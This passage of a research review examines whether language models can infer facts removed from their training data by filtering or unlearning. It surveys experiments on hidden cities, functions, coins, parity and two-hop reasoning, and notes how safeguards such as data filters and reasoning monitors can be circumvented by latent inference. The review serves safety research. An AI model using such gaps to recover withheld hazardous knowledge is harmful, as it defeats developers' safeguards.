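# Reconstruction of withheld knowledge from indirect traces in training data

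## What does it mean to withhold knowledge from a model, and what traces can remain?

A large language model learns nearly everything it can state about the world from its training text. Some of that text contains material the developer would rather the model did not have, such as private details about a living person, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers can remove such material before training, or they can train on everything and try to delete it from the finished model. Both approaches target explicit statements of a fact. Other documents may contain indirect evidence of the same fact, and a capable enough model might infer the fact by combining them.

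Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The text is divided into training documents, such as web pages, journal articles, forum threads and code files. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 550 billion tokens to train each model, even though the models were fairly small, at 6.9 billion weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of documents, usually to give the model a skill or a way of responding. Researchers also use it to teach a model new facts under controlled conditions, because few can afford to pretrain a new model for every experiment.

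Data filtering means removing documents or tokens on chosen topics before training. Software does the sorting because there are hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models to lack knowledge of certain dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. They began with a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. They removed the rest. In a less strict version, used for the last phase of training, they instead sent documents with two or more terms to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell the unwanted material from ordinary biology.

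Filters differ in what they target and how much text they remove at a time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, describes software that removed near-duplicate passages and then deleted or redacted personal data and sexual content. Detection tailored to individual harms was still only planned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. It acknowledges that accurate classifiers are hard to build for dual-use information, but still presents filtering as safer than relying on safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

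In unlearning, the developer changes an already trained model with the aim of removing chosen knowledge, though methods can fail to remove it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the usual motives: data-protection law such as the European Union's GDPR, copyright, and the expense of retraining from scratch without the offending text. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods suppress a fact at the last step, where the model turns its internal state into words, but leave it in the hidden representations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The paper bounds the information in the output and in the hidden representations separately. By its argument, a method can push the first close to zero while the second stays above zero, whatever happens at the last step.

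Unlearning complicates any test of inference. If a model produces a fact after unlearning, it may have worked the fact out from other things it knows, or unlearning may have failed to remove it. Filtering the fact out of the training data gives a cleaner test, provided the filter caught every statement of the fact, because the model then has no memory of it to draw on.

### Weights, prompts and unwritten reasoning

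A model can draw on its weights, which training has fixed, and on its prompt, which holds the user's question and any accompanying documents or search results. Filtering and unlearning change only the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) makes the same point about unlearning, and concludes that even a perfect unlearning method would need content filters alongside it.

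In the harder case, the prompt contains only a question, and it matters whether the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that can write out its reasoning can write 1989, then recall that Camilo José Cela won that year. If a model has to answer immediately and still names Cela, it has presumably combined the two facts internally. This is out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from training data that is not in the prompt, without writing out the steps.

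The word "presumably" is needed because, as Evans admits, one often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorised the answer. Evans says the best an experimenter can do is pick questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in any document. Some of the reasoning may also take place during training rather than when the question arrives, as the model finds a compact way to store what many documents have in common.

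### Four kinds of trace

A fact counts as withheld if a developer has removed explicit statements of it from the training data or has targeted it with an unlearning method. A trace is anything left in the training data that is relevant to the fact but doesn't state it.

Copies that the filter missed fit this definition poorly, since they state the fact in words the filter didn't detect. They belong on the list anyway because, from the outside, a model that learned the fact from a missed copy looks just like one that inferred it. Suppose a developer wants to withhold the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross (Wu and colleagues invented both people), and removes every document containing the two full names. A neighbour's blog post about Cami and her boy Wyatt gets through. *DETER* (2026) describes a further problem with such misses. It combines filtering with suppression, which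 uses extra training steps to push a model away from the filtered-out text, in this case medical text. A document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data and out of the suppression set, so suppression counteracts it only as far as the effect generalises.

Even if the filter catches every copy of the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother, including copies that use nicknames, two other documents remain. One gives Wyatt's father as Xavier Ross, and the other gives Camila's husband as Xavier Ross. These are supporting facts, meaning retained facts that together imply the withheld one. Wu and colleagues built their test of unlearning around such cases, and they count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from what remains. The deduction is certain in their dataset because a husband's child in its invented families is always his wife's child too. Real families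 can include stepchildren, so the same two documents would only make the fact likely.

Evidence can also be spread so thinly across the data that no small group of documents reveals the withheld fact. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) uses a biased coin as an example. Each training document records one or a few flips, and the withheld fact is whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. One flip is very weak evidence. The two candidate values are each only 0.05 from their midpoint, and over a hundred or so flips, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true probability by about 0.04 by chance. By the paper's calculation, telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 data points. A filter that judges documents one at a time would miss this evidence because no single document is objectionable.

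Finally, the withheld fact may follow from general principles. A developer could delete every document that gives the time a two-metre pendulum takes to swing out and back, but any school physics book would still contain the formula for small swings, T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a length of two metres the formula gives about 2.84 seconds, so no remaining document has to mention a two-metre pendulum. To remove this trace, the developer would have to remove the physics and lose every other use of it.

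The boundaries between these kinds are soft. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which is not. Latent information ranges from simple deductions from observed information to the complex patterns that people tend to call capabilities. The family example is near the simple end, the pendulum is somewhat further along, and a model's general competence in chemistry or programming would be further still. Removing information further along this spectrum also means giving up more training data, from one more sentence about the Ross family to the material on mechanics.

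### Why implied does not mean known

A training corpus can imply a fact that neither its readers nor a model trained on it can state. For example, the rules of chess alone determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so a corpus containing the rules implies the answer. Nobody knows that answer, because no computer can search enough of the possible games.

A fact can follow from the training documents, by logic or statistics, without the model having learned it. Whether the model has learned it depends on its particular weights and the training that produced them. To get from the documents to the fact, the model must have stored the relevant pieces, combined the right ones and carried out the computation, and it can fail at any of these steps.

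Withheld values can be hard to reconstruct even when the arithmetic is easy. Suppose there are three hidden values, X1, X2 and X3, each either 0 or 1. One document states that X1 + X2 is odd, another that X2 + X3 is even, and a third that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Anyone who sees all three statements together can compare the first with the last to find that X3 is 0, which makes X2 also 0 and X1 equal to 1. But a model in training sees the statements separately, and no single statement gives any hint about any one value. If X1 + X2 is odd, for example, X1 could still be either 0 or 1, so the model has no partial progress to build on. Treutlein and colleagues include such puzzles, known as parity problems, among their tests, and note that researchers have long studied them as a hard case for learning.

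Models can also struggle with much simpler implications. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes training models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then asking about a < c with neither premise in the prompt. The models mostly beat chance by a statistically significant margin but did not reason consistently. This is an ordinary result for a model, although a person who accepted both premises and then wavered on the conclusion would seem not to have understood them.

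A developer who lists everything the remaining data imply will overstate what today's model has learned. Testing that model, however, may understate what a larger model could infer from the same data, or what the same model could work out if allowed to write out its steps.

### Swanson's two literatures

Human readers have the same problem. In a well-documented case from 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago noticed a connection between two bodies of medical research. One reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood and blood vessels, and can make blood less viscous. The other reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which the small vessels of the fingers and toes constrict sharply in the cold. Fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients. Swanson found no sign that anyone had proposed this in print.

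Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, and noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other article cites the two together. They expected such pairs to be common because scientists cope with the growth of science by splitting into specialties, and the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. A thousand fields make 499,500 pairs, more than any research community can check.

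A controlled trial of 32 Raynaud's patients at Albany Medical College soon tested the hypothesis, and Swanson took the result as support in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The full publication, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), reports that after six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack began rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Patients with the primary form of the condition benefited, but those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not. The trial was small, and its finding was slightly more specific than what the two literatures had implied. This is consistent with Swanson and Smalheiser's view that such links are leads worth investigating, not proofs.

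*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* returned to the Raynaud's case and ranked candidate links by how many intermediate relationships they shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th by this count and 1,512th by a statistical measure that the paper also tried. The link was in the published record, but picking it out from more than a thousand higher-ranked candidates took judgement that the record did not supply.

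Hardly any specialist in Swanson's time had read both literatures, but a language model's training data may well include both. The model would still have to connect the right pieces among a vast number of wrong ones.

In June 2024 Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a language model could recover a hazardous fact after a developer had redacted every statement of it from the training data. Implicit evidence may survive, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, and the question was whether a model could combine that evidence across many documents without a chain of thought and without looking anything up. They called this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring a hidden value, the latent value, from many training documents, none of which states it. They used harmless facts in place of the hazardous one, such as the identity of a city that the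 training documents described only by its distance from other cities.

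## Can a model infer a fact that no training document states?

A model can infer a fact that no training document states in simple cases, but not reliably. *Connecting the Dots* reports successes on five kinds of hidden fact with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and repeats one of the five experiments on Meta's Llama 3. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the three GPT-3.5 versions from between June 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe systems several generations behind today's.

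Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned existing chat models rather than pretraining one on redacted text. The fine-tuning documents were about something new, usually under a meaningless name, so that the models couldn't have read the hidden fact anywhere.

All five experiments have the same structure. Let z be the latent value, for instance that a place labelled City 50337 is Paris. One function, φ_T, turns z into training documents, and another, φ_E, turns z into test questions:

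d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z)

The tilde means that the documents d and the questions Q are drawn at random from the possible outputs of φ_T and φ_E. If z is Paris, φ_T might produce a statement that City 50337 is a certain number of kilometres from Santiago, and φ_E might produce a question about which country City 50337 is in. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well must require having learned z. No training document appears in the prompt at test time. With one exception, in the experiment on functions, the researchers never trained a model on the kind of question they later asked it. A model could therefore learn to predict distances very well without any practice at naming a city.

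### Finding a city from its distances

The researchers hid five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They gave each a random label and chose 500 known cities to compare it with. They chose each known city by picking a country at random and taking its most populous unused city, so that countries with many large towns would not dominate. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, because a distance of 20 km to Versailles would make Paris easy to guess.

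About half of the documents gave a distance, and the rest gave a compass direction, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. The researchers started from the true distance, added a random error of up to 200 km either way, converted about half of the results to miles and rounded to the nearest hundred. They added the error so that a model could not match the figure to one it remembered from pretraining.

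One distance isn't enough to locate a hidden city on a flat map. Suppose known city B lies 2,800 km due east of known city A. If the hidden city is 2,600 km from A, it could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around A. If it is also 3,000 km from B, it must be at one of the two points where that circle crosses a 3,000 km circle around B. Both points are 1,000 km east of A, one 2,400 km north and the other 2,400 km south. (By Pythagoras, 1,000² + 2,400² = 2,600² and 1,800² + 2,400² = 3,000².) A third known city, C, lies 1,000 km east and 4,900 km north of A. The northern point is 2,500 km from C and the southern point is 7,300 km from it, so a reported distance of 2,500 km leaves only the northern one.

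The random error and the rounding turn each circle into a band roughly 500 km wide. Three such bands can overlap in an area with many towns, but the overlap of hundreds is much smaller. Each hidden city had 5,000 documents, covering 500 known cities with two kinds of statement and five wordings of each. Another 45 per city compared the hidden cities with one another and with themselves, for a total of 5,045 per city and 25,225 in all.

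Someone with a globe, a pair of compasses and the full list could find the city fairly easily. The model was never given the full list at once, and its training did not reward it for naming a city.

The researchers fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models on this data, with different labels and wordings for each, and each model saw every document once. On known cities left out of training, the models' distances were off by 283 km on average. When asked directly which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time, excluding refusals. The models could also pick Paris from a list that included Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. In another test, they chose a common food of the hidden city from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries. They gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. That question takes an extra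 step, since the model has to get from the label to the country before it can identify the dish.

The models did worse at predicting distances to cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, although these should be easy for a model that has worked out where the city is. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing numbers outside the range they had trained on. Whatever the cause, a model could name the city and still fail to use that knowledge on a question very similar to its training task.

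The prompts also helped the models. Each one, in training and in testing, began with a statement that the model was working for a GPS company that gives real cities ID numbers, and that it had access to the cities' real names. This was a strong hint about what the model had to infer, and a redacted training corpus would not usually contain such a hint.

The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities to hide. When they tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when they added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Pretraining had made well-known cities such likely answers that the evidence couldn't outweigh that bias. The same bias helps a model infer a withheld fact if the truth is also the popular answer, but a private detail or an obscure technical fact is more like Ankara, where the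 bias favoured a wrong answer.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

A score of 56% means little unless we know how often the model would have given the same answers anyway. A fine-tuned model that ignored the labels and always answered Paris would be right about one hidden city in five, averaging 20% without having inferred anything.

For most of their tests, the researchers computed a baseline by keeping the correct answer fixed and shuffling the prompts. For example, they measured how often the model said Paris when the question was about one of the other labels. A model that always says Paris would have a baseline of 100% for Paris and 0% for the other four cities. The average is 20%, the same as the model's accuracy, so it would get no credit for guessing. The same model before fine-tuning would be a less useful baseline, because a chat model that has never heard of City 50337 mostly refuses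 to say what it is. It scores close to zero, which makes any model that habitually guesses look impressive by comparison.

Shuffling also detects a model that has learned which answers are possible but not which label each belongs to. In the experiment on functions, a model that picked among the 19 possible answers regardless of the function's name would score 1 in 19 on both the real and the shuffled questions. The baseline is therefore fairly strict, since it gives no credit for learning the list of answers, which would itself be a partial inference from the data.

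Multiple-choice questions avoid the refusals, so the researchers did use the original model as the baseline for those about cities. They then found another bias, which is that models tend to choose the central country from a set of neighbours. If the options had been France and its closest neighbours, a model could have scored well by picking the central one. To avoid this, the researchers used countries around Belgium: France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom.

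### Functions, mixtures, coins and parity

In the other four experiments, the hidden fact is a rule or a number instead of a place. In the functions experiment, each document was a short piece of Python code that applied a function with a random six-letter name to a whole number and gave the result. A single document isn't enough to identify the function. If it shows the function turning 19 into 6, for example, the function could divide by three and round down, or it could subtract 13. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 19 functions at once, with 96,000 documents, and then asked it to write each function's definition.

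The models defined most of the simple functions correctly at least some of the time. They could also give an input that would produce a stated output, although training had only gone from input to output. They struggled with the more complex affine functions, which multiply the input and then add a constant, such as −5x + 3.

Results varied widely, even between functions that look equally easy. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. Their wrong answers for x + 5 were often x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to give the exact number. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference and say some of it may be noise.

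The researchers repeated the experiment with rarer functions that added or subtracted larger numbers, up to about 900. This tested whether the models had simply seen the original functions so often in pretraining that a few examples were enough to recall them. The models also did well on the rarer functions, including x + 883. They presumably had not stored many examples of x + 883, though pretraining had certainly covered addition and the number 883.

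Combining two learned functions was much harder. The task was too difficult without practice, so the researchers trained the models on combinations of eight of the functions and tested them on combinations of the rest. They also kept the inputs small. Even so, the models beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs.

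In all of these experiments, the model can attach what it learns to a name, such as City 50337. Traces of a withheld fact would not usually come with such a label, so the researchers removed it in another experiment. For each document, they picked one function at random from a pair and showed three inputs with their outputs. No document named the function or mentioned that there were two. The researchers trained two GPT-3.5 models on each of the ten possible pairs of five candidate functions.

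These models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but were much worse at identifying the functions they had learned. When asked to select every function in use from five candidates, with credit only for choosing exactly the right two, they beat the baseline, but their absolute scores were low. They also beat the baseline at identifying how many functions there were. Performance improved when the question began with a prompt in the style of the training documents, with the outputs blanked out. The familiar format may have partly served as a name, and *Connecting the Dots* acknowledges that the experiment still depends on the model associating information with a particular format.

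A model can have a pattern in its weights, and use it in its outputs, without being able to state it. Asking a model about withheld knowledge may therefore fail to reveal that knowledge, even when the model's predictions based on it are nearly perfect.

The coin experiment shows this even more clearly. Each document recorded a single flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. GPT-3.5 could generally identify which side a coin favoured and use that in a betting game, but it couldn't tell the biased coins from the fair ones. GPT-4 could do both.

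The hardest question was whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. Every model preferred 0.8, including those whose coin was really 0.7, but the models trained on a 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the strength of this preference alone for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Comparing probabilities across many models showed that the information had reached the weights, which a single model's answer would not have revealed.

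Part of the trouble was that the models overestimated how biased the coins were. Even on the training task, they treated a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as if it did so more than 90% of the time. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest the cause might be the earlier training that turned these models into chat assistants, or something in OpenAI's fine-tuning service that outsiders can't see.

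The last experiment used parity problems like the puzzle with X1, X2 and X3 above. It had eight hidden variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document stated whether the sum of four, five or six of them was odd or even. After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a single variable, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in other code, for example to predict which of two words a program would print.

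This result is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because some documents imply the value of a single variable without stating it. The researchers drew the variables with replacement, so the same one could appear several times in a document, and any variable that appears twice cancels out. For example, the parity of A + A + B + B + C gives the value of C. Counting the possible draws shows that about 18% of the five-variable documents reduce to a single variable in this way. If the three lengths are equally common, that is about 6% of all documents, or nearly 2,000. The model would still have to infer the value from the cancellation and use it to answer a new kind of question, but these documents provided easy starting points that a pure parity problem would lack.

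### The same documents in the prompt

The researchers tested whether a model identifies a city better from documents in its prompt than from what it retained from training. Supplying examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. They gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 relevant training documents and then asked the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning.

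In-context learning did worse than fine-tuning in all five experiments, averaged over the questions in each. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. It beat the baseline on functions and mixtures, but by less than fine-tuning did.

The comparison favored fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model could learn from thousands of relevant documents and the prompt had room for only 200. The researchers doubt this explains the gap, because increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement. A newer model, GPT-4o, did better than GPT-3.5 with the city documents in its prompt, but not as well as fine-tuning could.

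Treutlein and colleagues take the result as evidence that a fine-tuned model probably learns the city during fine-tuning and only has to recall it when asked. The model could instead memorise individual distances and work out the city from them when asked. But if it can't work out the city with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from remembered ones.

That is a reasonable argument, though not a proof. Reading a document in a prompt and recalling something from the weights are different processes, and a model could be better at combining what it recalls. The researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate inference from training data, did not try to optimize in-context learning, and explicitly do not claim that fine-tuning would do better in general. Allowing a chain of thought could have changed the outcome, since a model can easily solve the parity problem if it can write down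 the statements and cancel terms.

For data filtering, when the model makes the inference matters more than which method performed better. If a model infers the hidden value during training, the finished weights already contain it. A developer can't then prevent the inference by restricting the prompt or monitoring the model's written reasoning, because the inference has already happened.

### Did the larger model infer more?

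The researchers trained GPT-4 on four of the five tasks, leaving out functions because of the cost. On average it beat GPT-3.5 on all four. On the city documents, GPT-4 also learned the training task better, with an error of about 180 km compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5, so better distance predictions may explain some of its advantage there. On coins, mixtures and parity, the two models learned the training task about equally well, but GPT-4 still did better on the questions about the hidden values, so it seems to have inferred more from the same data.

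The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence that the ability grows with scale. OpenAI has not said how the two models differ in architecture, pretraining data or the way its service fine-tunes them. The researchers also ran fewer copies of GPT-4, and they had chosen the training settings by experimenting on GPT-3.5, which if anything should have favoured GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was not better at everything: when asked directly, it was no better at telling a coin with a bias of 0.7 from one with a bias of 0.8.

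Llama 3 allows a cleaner comparison, because its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions belong to one family and the researchers controlled the fine-tuning. They tested only parity, with 384,000 training examples for each model. Both models beat the baseline, but the smaller was better at stating a variable's value, and the larger was better at using the values inside other code. *Connecting the Dots* says only that the ability may improve with scale, and calls for a careful study within a single model family.

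### From purpose-built data to a real training corpus

The researchers built each dataset to teach one kind of hidden structure. In the city experiment, every document was about at least one of the five hidden places. A real corpus would mix the same evidence with far more unrelated text. If each of the 5,045 documents about Paris were 50 tokens long, together they would make up about one part in two million of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. A model might never detect such a faint pattern, or the pattern might not help it predict the rest of the text.

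Treutlein and colleagues accept that irrelevant documents could make the inference harder, but they think pretraining could also make it easier. Real text is far more varied than thousands of rephrasings of the same two questions, and that variety might help a model generalise. Their experiments cannot show which effect is larger. In 2024, they judged that then-current models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, because those cases would require much more complex reasoning and the models were unreliable even at the simple version.

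A further difference is that the experiments withheld only the link between Paris and a label. The models had already learned about Paris, including its food and its distance from Santiago. A developer who removes a dangerous fact may be removing something for which the model has no concept, and linking a new name to an existing concept is probably easier than forming a new concept.

### Replications on newer models

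The closest replication supports that suspicion. Wang, Engels and colleagues (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025) repeated the city and function experiments on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with published weights. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to chosen layers (the successive stages of a model's computation).

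In the replication, the fine-tuned model showed an ability to answer questions about the hidden city or function when it had an add-on to a single layer, but almost none when it had add-ons to every layer. For the function 3x + 2, accuracy with the single-layer add-on was high across a range of early and middle layers. For Tokyo, the add-on produced what the paper calls "non-trivial" generalisation only in layers 14 to 16. The researchers suggest that the smaller add-on works better because it is less prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to generalise from them.

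Both cases used the same training data and differed only in the fine-tuning method. So if a model fails to infer a withheld fact, its developer can't conclude that the evidence in the data is too weak, because a model trained slightly differently might succeed.

Wang and colleagues also found that the single-layer add-on pushed the model's internal state in almost the same direction for nearly any text. They then trained a steering vector instead, a fixed list of numbers added to the internal state wherever the code name appears, and it worked as well or better. They think the original model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses for all sorts of questions about the city. On this account, fine-tuning pushes the code name towards that representation because doing so improves the distance predictions, and the same push connects the code name to everything else the model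 has learned about Tokyo.

On this account, the inference is less like detective work than its name suggests. The account would also explain why famous cities were easier to find than obscure ones, if the model represents famous cities more strongly. But it has gaps, and the researchers themselves call it a fuzzy hypothesis. The learned push should resemble the difference between the model's internal states for the real name and for the code name, but it usually doesn't. Training again from a different random start also produces a noticeably different push.

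Other follow-ups study whether models can infer facts about their own behaviour rather than about the world. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) trained models to take the risky option in a series of choices, without labelling it as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-taking. Wang and colleagues reproduced this on Gemma, and in this experiment add-ons to every layer worked about as well as an add-on to the best single layer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats such self-descriptions and the results of Treutlein and colleagues as examples of inductive out-of-context reasoning.

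*Self-Interpretability* (2025) extended the idea to hidden quantities. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini learned, through fine-tuning on examples, to make decisions that gave particular weights to different attributes of the options. The models were then asked how much weight they gave each attribute, and their answers correlated with the weights actually guiding their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about sensible preferences can't account for the result. GPT-4o's answers were still far from accurate, accounting for about 29% of the variation in the real weights.

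In all of these studies, the model gets help from ordinary pretraining. Two other studies, both from 2026, remove that help by training small models from scratch on statements about places. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) identifies each city only by a code and gives the model the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two line segments cross. It then uses fine-tuning to add new cities from an invented place called Atlantis. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses a world of 5,175 cities and also withholds their coordinates. Because the models have no prior knowledge of cities such as Paris, they have to build any map they use from the relations they are given.

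These models answer geometry questions and don't name or describe anything, so they test only part of what Treutlein and colleagues tested, but they allow many more repetitions. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* trained the same six-layer model 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. According to the paper, how well a model later generalises from fine-tuning depends on the internal representation that its pretraining run happened to produce.

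## How far does such inference reach, and what stops it?

In the experiments on cities, functions and coins, thousands of documents contained evidence about the same hidden value, but a withheld fact may leave far fewer traces. Suppose a developer removes every statement of where Russ's wife was born, but one remaining document names her as Hay and another gives Hay's birthplace as Showing. Anyone who reads both can work out the answer. Several language models from 2024 learned both facts but couldn't combine them unless they wrote out the intermediate step.

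### Two facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented Russ, Hay and Showing for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* so that no model could have seen the answer in pretraining. The question about Russ's wife takes two hops, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing, with Hay as the bridge.

The researchers generated 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two separate facts and the combined question, answered with and without a chain of thought, to give the models plenty of practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined question for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways, which made 68,580 training examples.

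Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models could recall the separate facts, and they did well on questions that combined them when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the coin experiment, the models' probabilities had contained information that their answers didn't. Balesni and colleagues checked for this in the two models where it was possible, and found that the correct city was about as probable as a random city from the other answers.

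The order in which a model stores its facts doesn't seem to explain the failure alone. A model's layers run in a fixed sequence, so it has to look up Russ's wife, Hay, in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. But if facts landed in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have scored around 50%. The researchers also trained the first set of facts into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second set into later ones, but the model still performed close to chance. When they rewarded the model for representing Hay internally as it read "Russ's spouse", it learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

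Llama 3 did beat chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. It may have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing, because the document mentions one and later the other, rather than combining the two facts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) derives a matching result for a simplified model. Training on A → B and B → C separately does not let the model go straight from A to C, but joining them in one training sequence can. Llama 3 also beat chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with ten unrelated chains.

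The most informative success came when the researchers replaced one invented fact with a real one. They trained Llama 3 to recall that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked it who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of about 20 such facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without a chain of thought, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the combined questions, or about three in ten of those for which it could recall the real fact. It couldn't have memorised these answers because the people didn't exist. The city experiment was similar in that fine-tuning tied a new label to a place the model had already learned about.

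Balesni and colleagues originally called the failure the "two-hop curse". The current version of their paper is more cautious, concluding that models can do two-hop reasoning without writing it out and that the experimental set-up strongly affects whether they succeed. Tests with real facts can overstate the ability, because some pretraining document may already connect the two facts. Tests with invented facts may understate it, because fine-tuning is an unusual way for a model to learn about the world.

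### Stating a fact and using it

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is in how the model represents Hay, who links the two facts. Hay is the output when the model learns who Russ married, but the input when it learns where she was born. An internal state that is good for producing the word "Hay" may be no use for looking up facts about her.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence for a version of this explanation. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to change facts about real people and things, for example making someone a citizen of Japan. Shi then tested whether the models could combine a new fact with another fact, for example to name the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such questions. With the original facts, they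 had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same questions.

Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the words for "that person's country" with its state when reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. The second hop worked once the bridge was in a form the later layers could use. Shi also designed a training method to write facts in that form, which raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 62–71%.

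The models in Shi's main tests already knew the bridges, so the results don't explain the complete failure with Hay. They do suggest that models combine facts from pretraining more readily than facts added afterwards, although a model may have memorised some of the combined answers about real people. The supporting facts that a data filter leaves behind would normally come from pretraining, so fine-tuning experiments may understate how often a model trained on filtered data could combine them.

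Pretraining doesn't guarantee the skill either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three matched each of these people with someone born in the same year, and the last asked for the birth year of one of the matched people. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models only had to combine them. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

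In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a synthetic corpus in which some bridges never appeared in a two-hop example. A standard transformer answered almost no questions about those bridges. Two variants of a modified design, which passes the bridge back through the network as if it were a new word, answered them almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When the modified design had to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

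These experiments used GPT-4o or much smaller models, so they don't settle what today's largest models can do. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between written and unwritten reasoning narrows as models grow, though larger models may also have memorised more of the answers. In its summary of earlier work, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the failures vary across subjects and settings, and that models often retrieve the correct bridge without using it in later layers.

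### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

A question about Russ's wife gives the model a name to start from. *Out-of-Context Abduction* instead tests whether a model can find the relevant facts when the prompt contains only their consequences. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as rain for a wet lawn.

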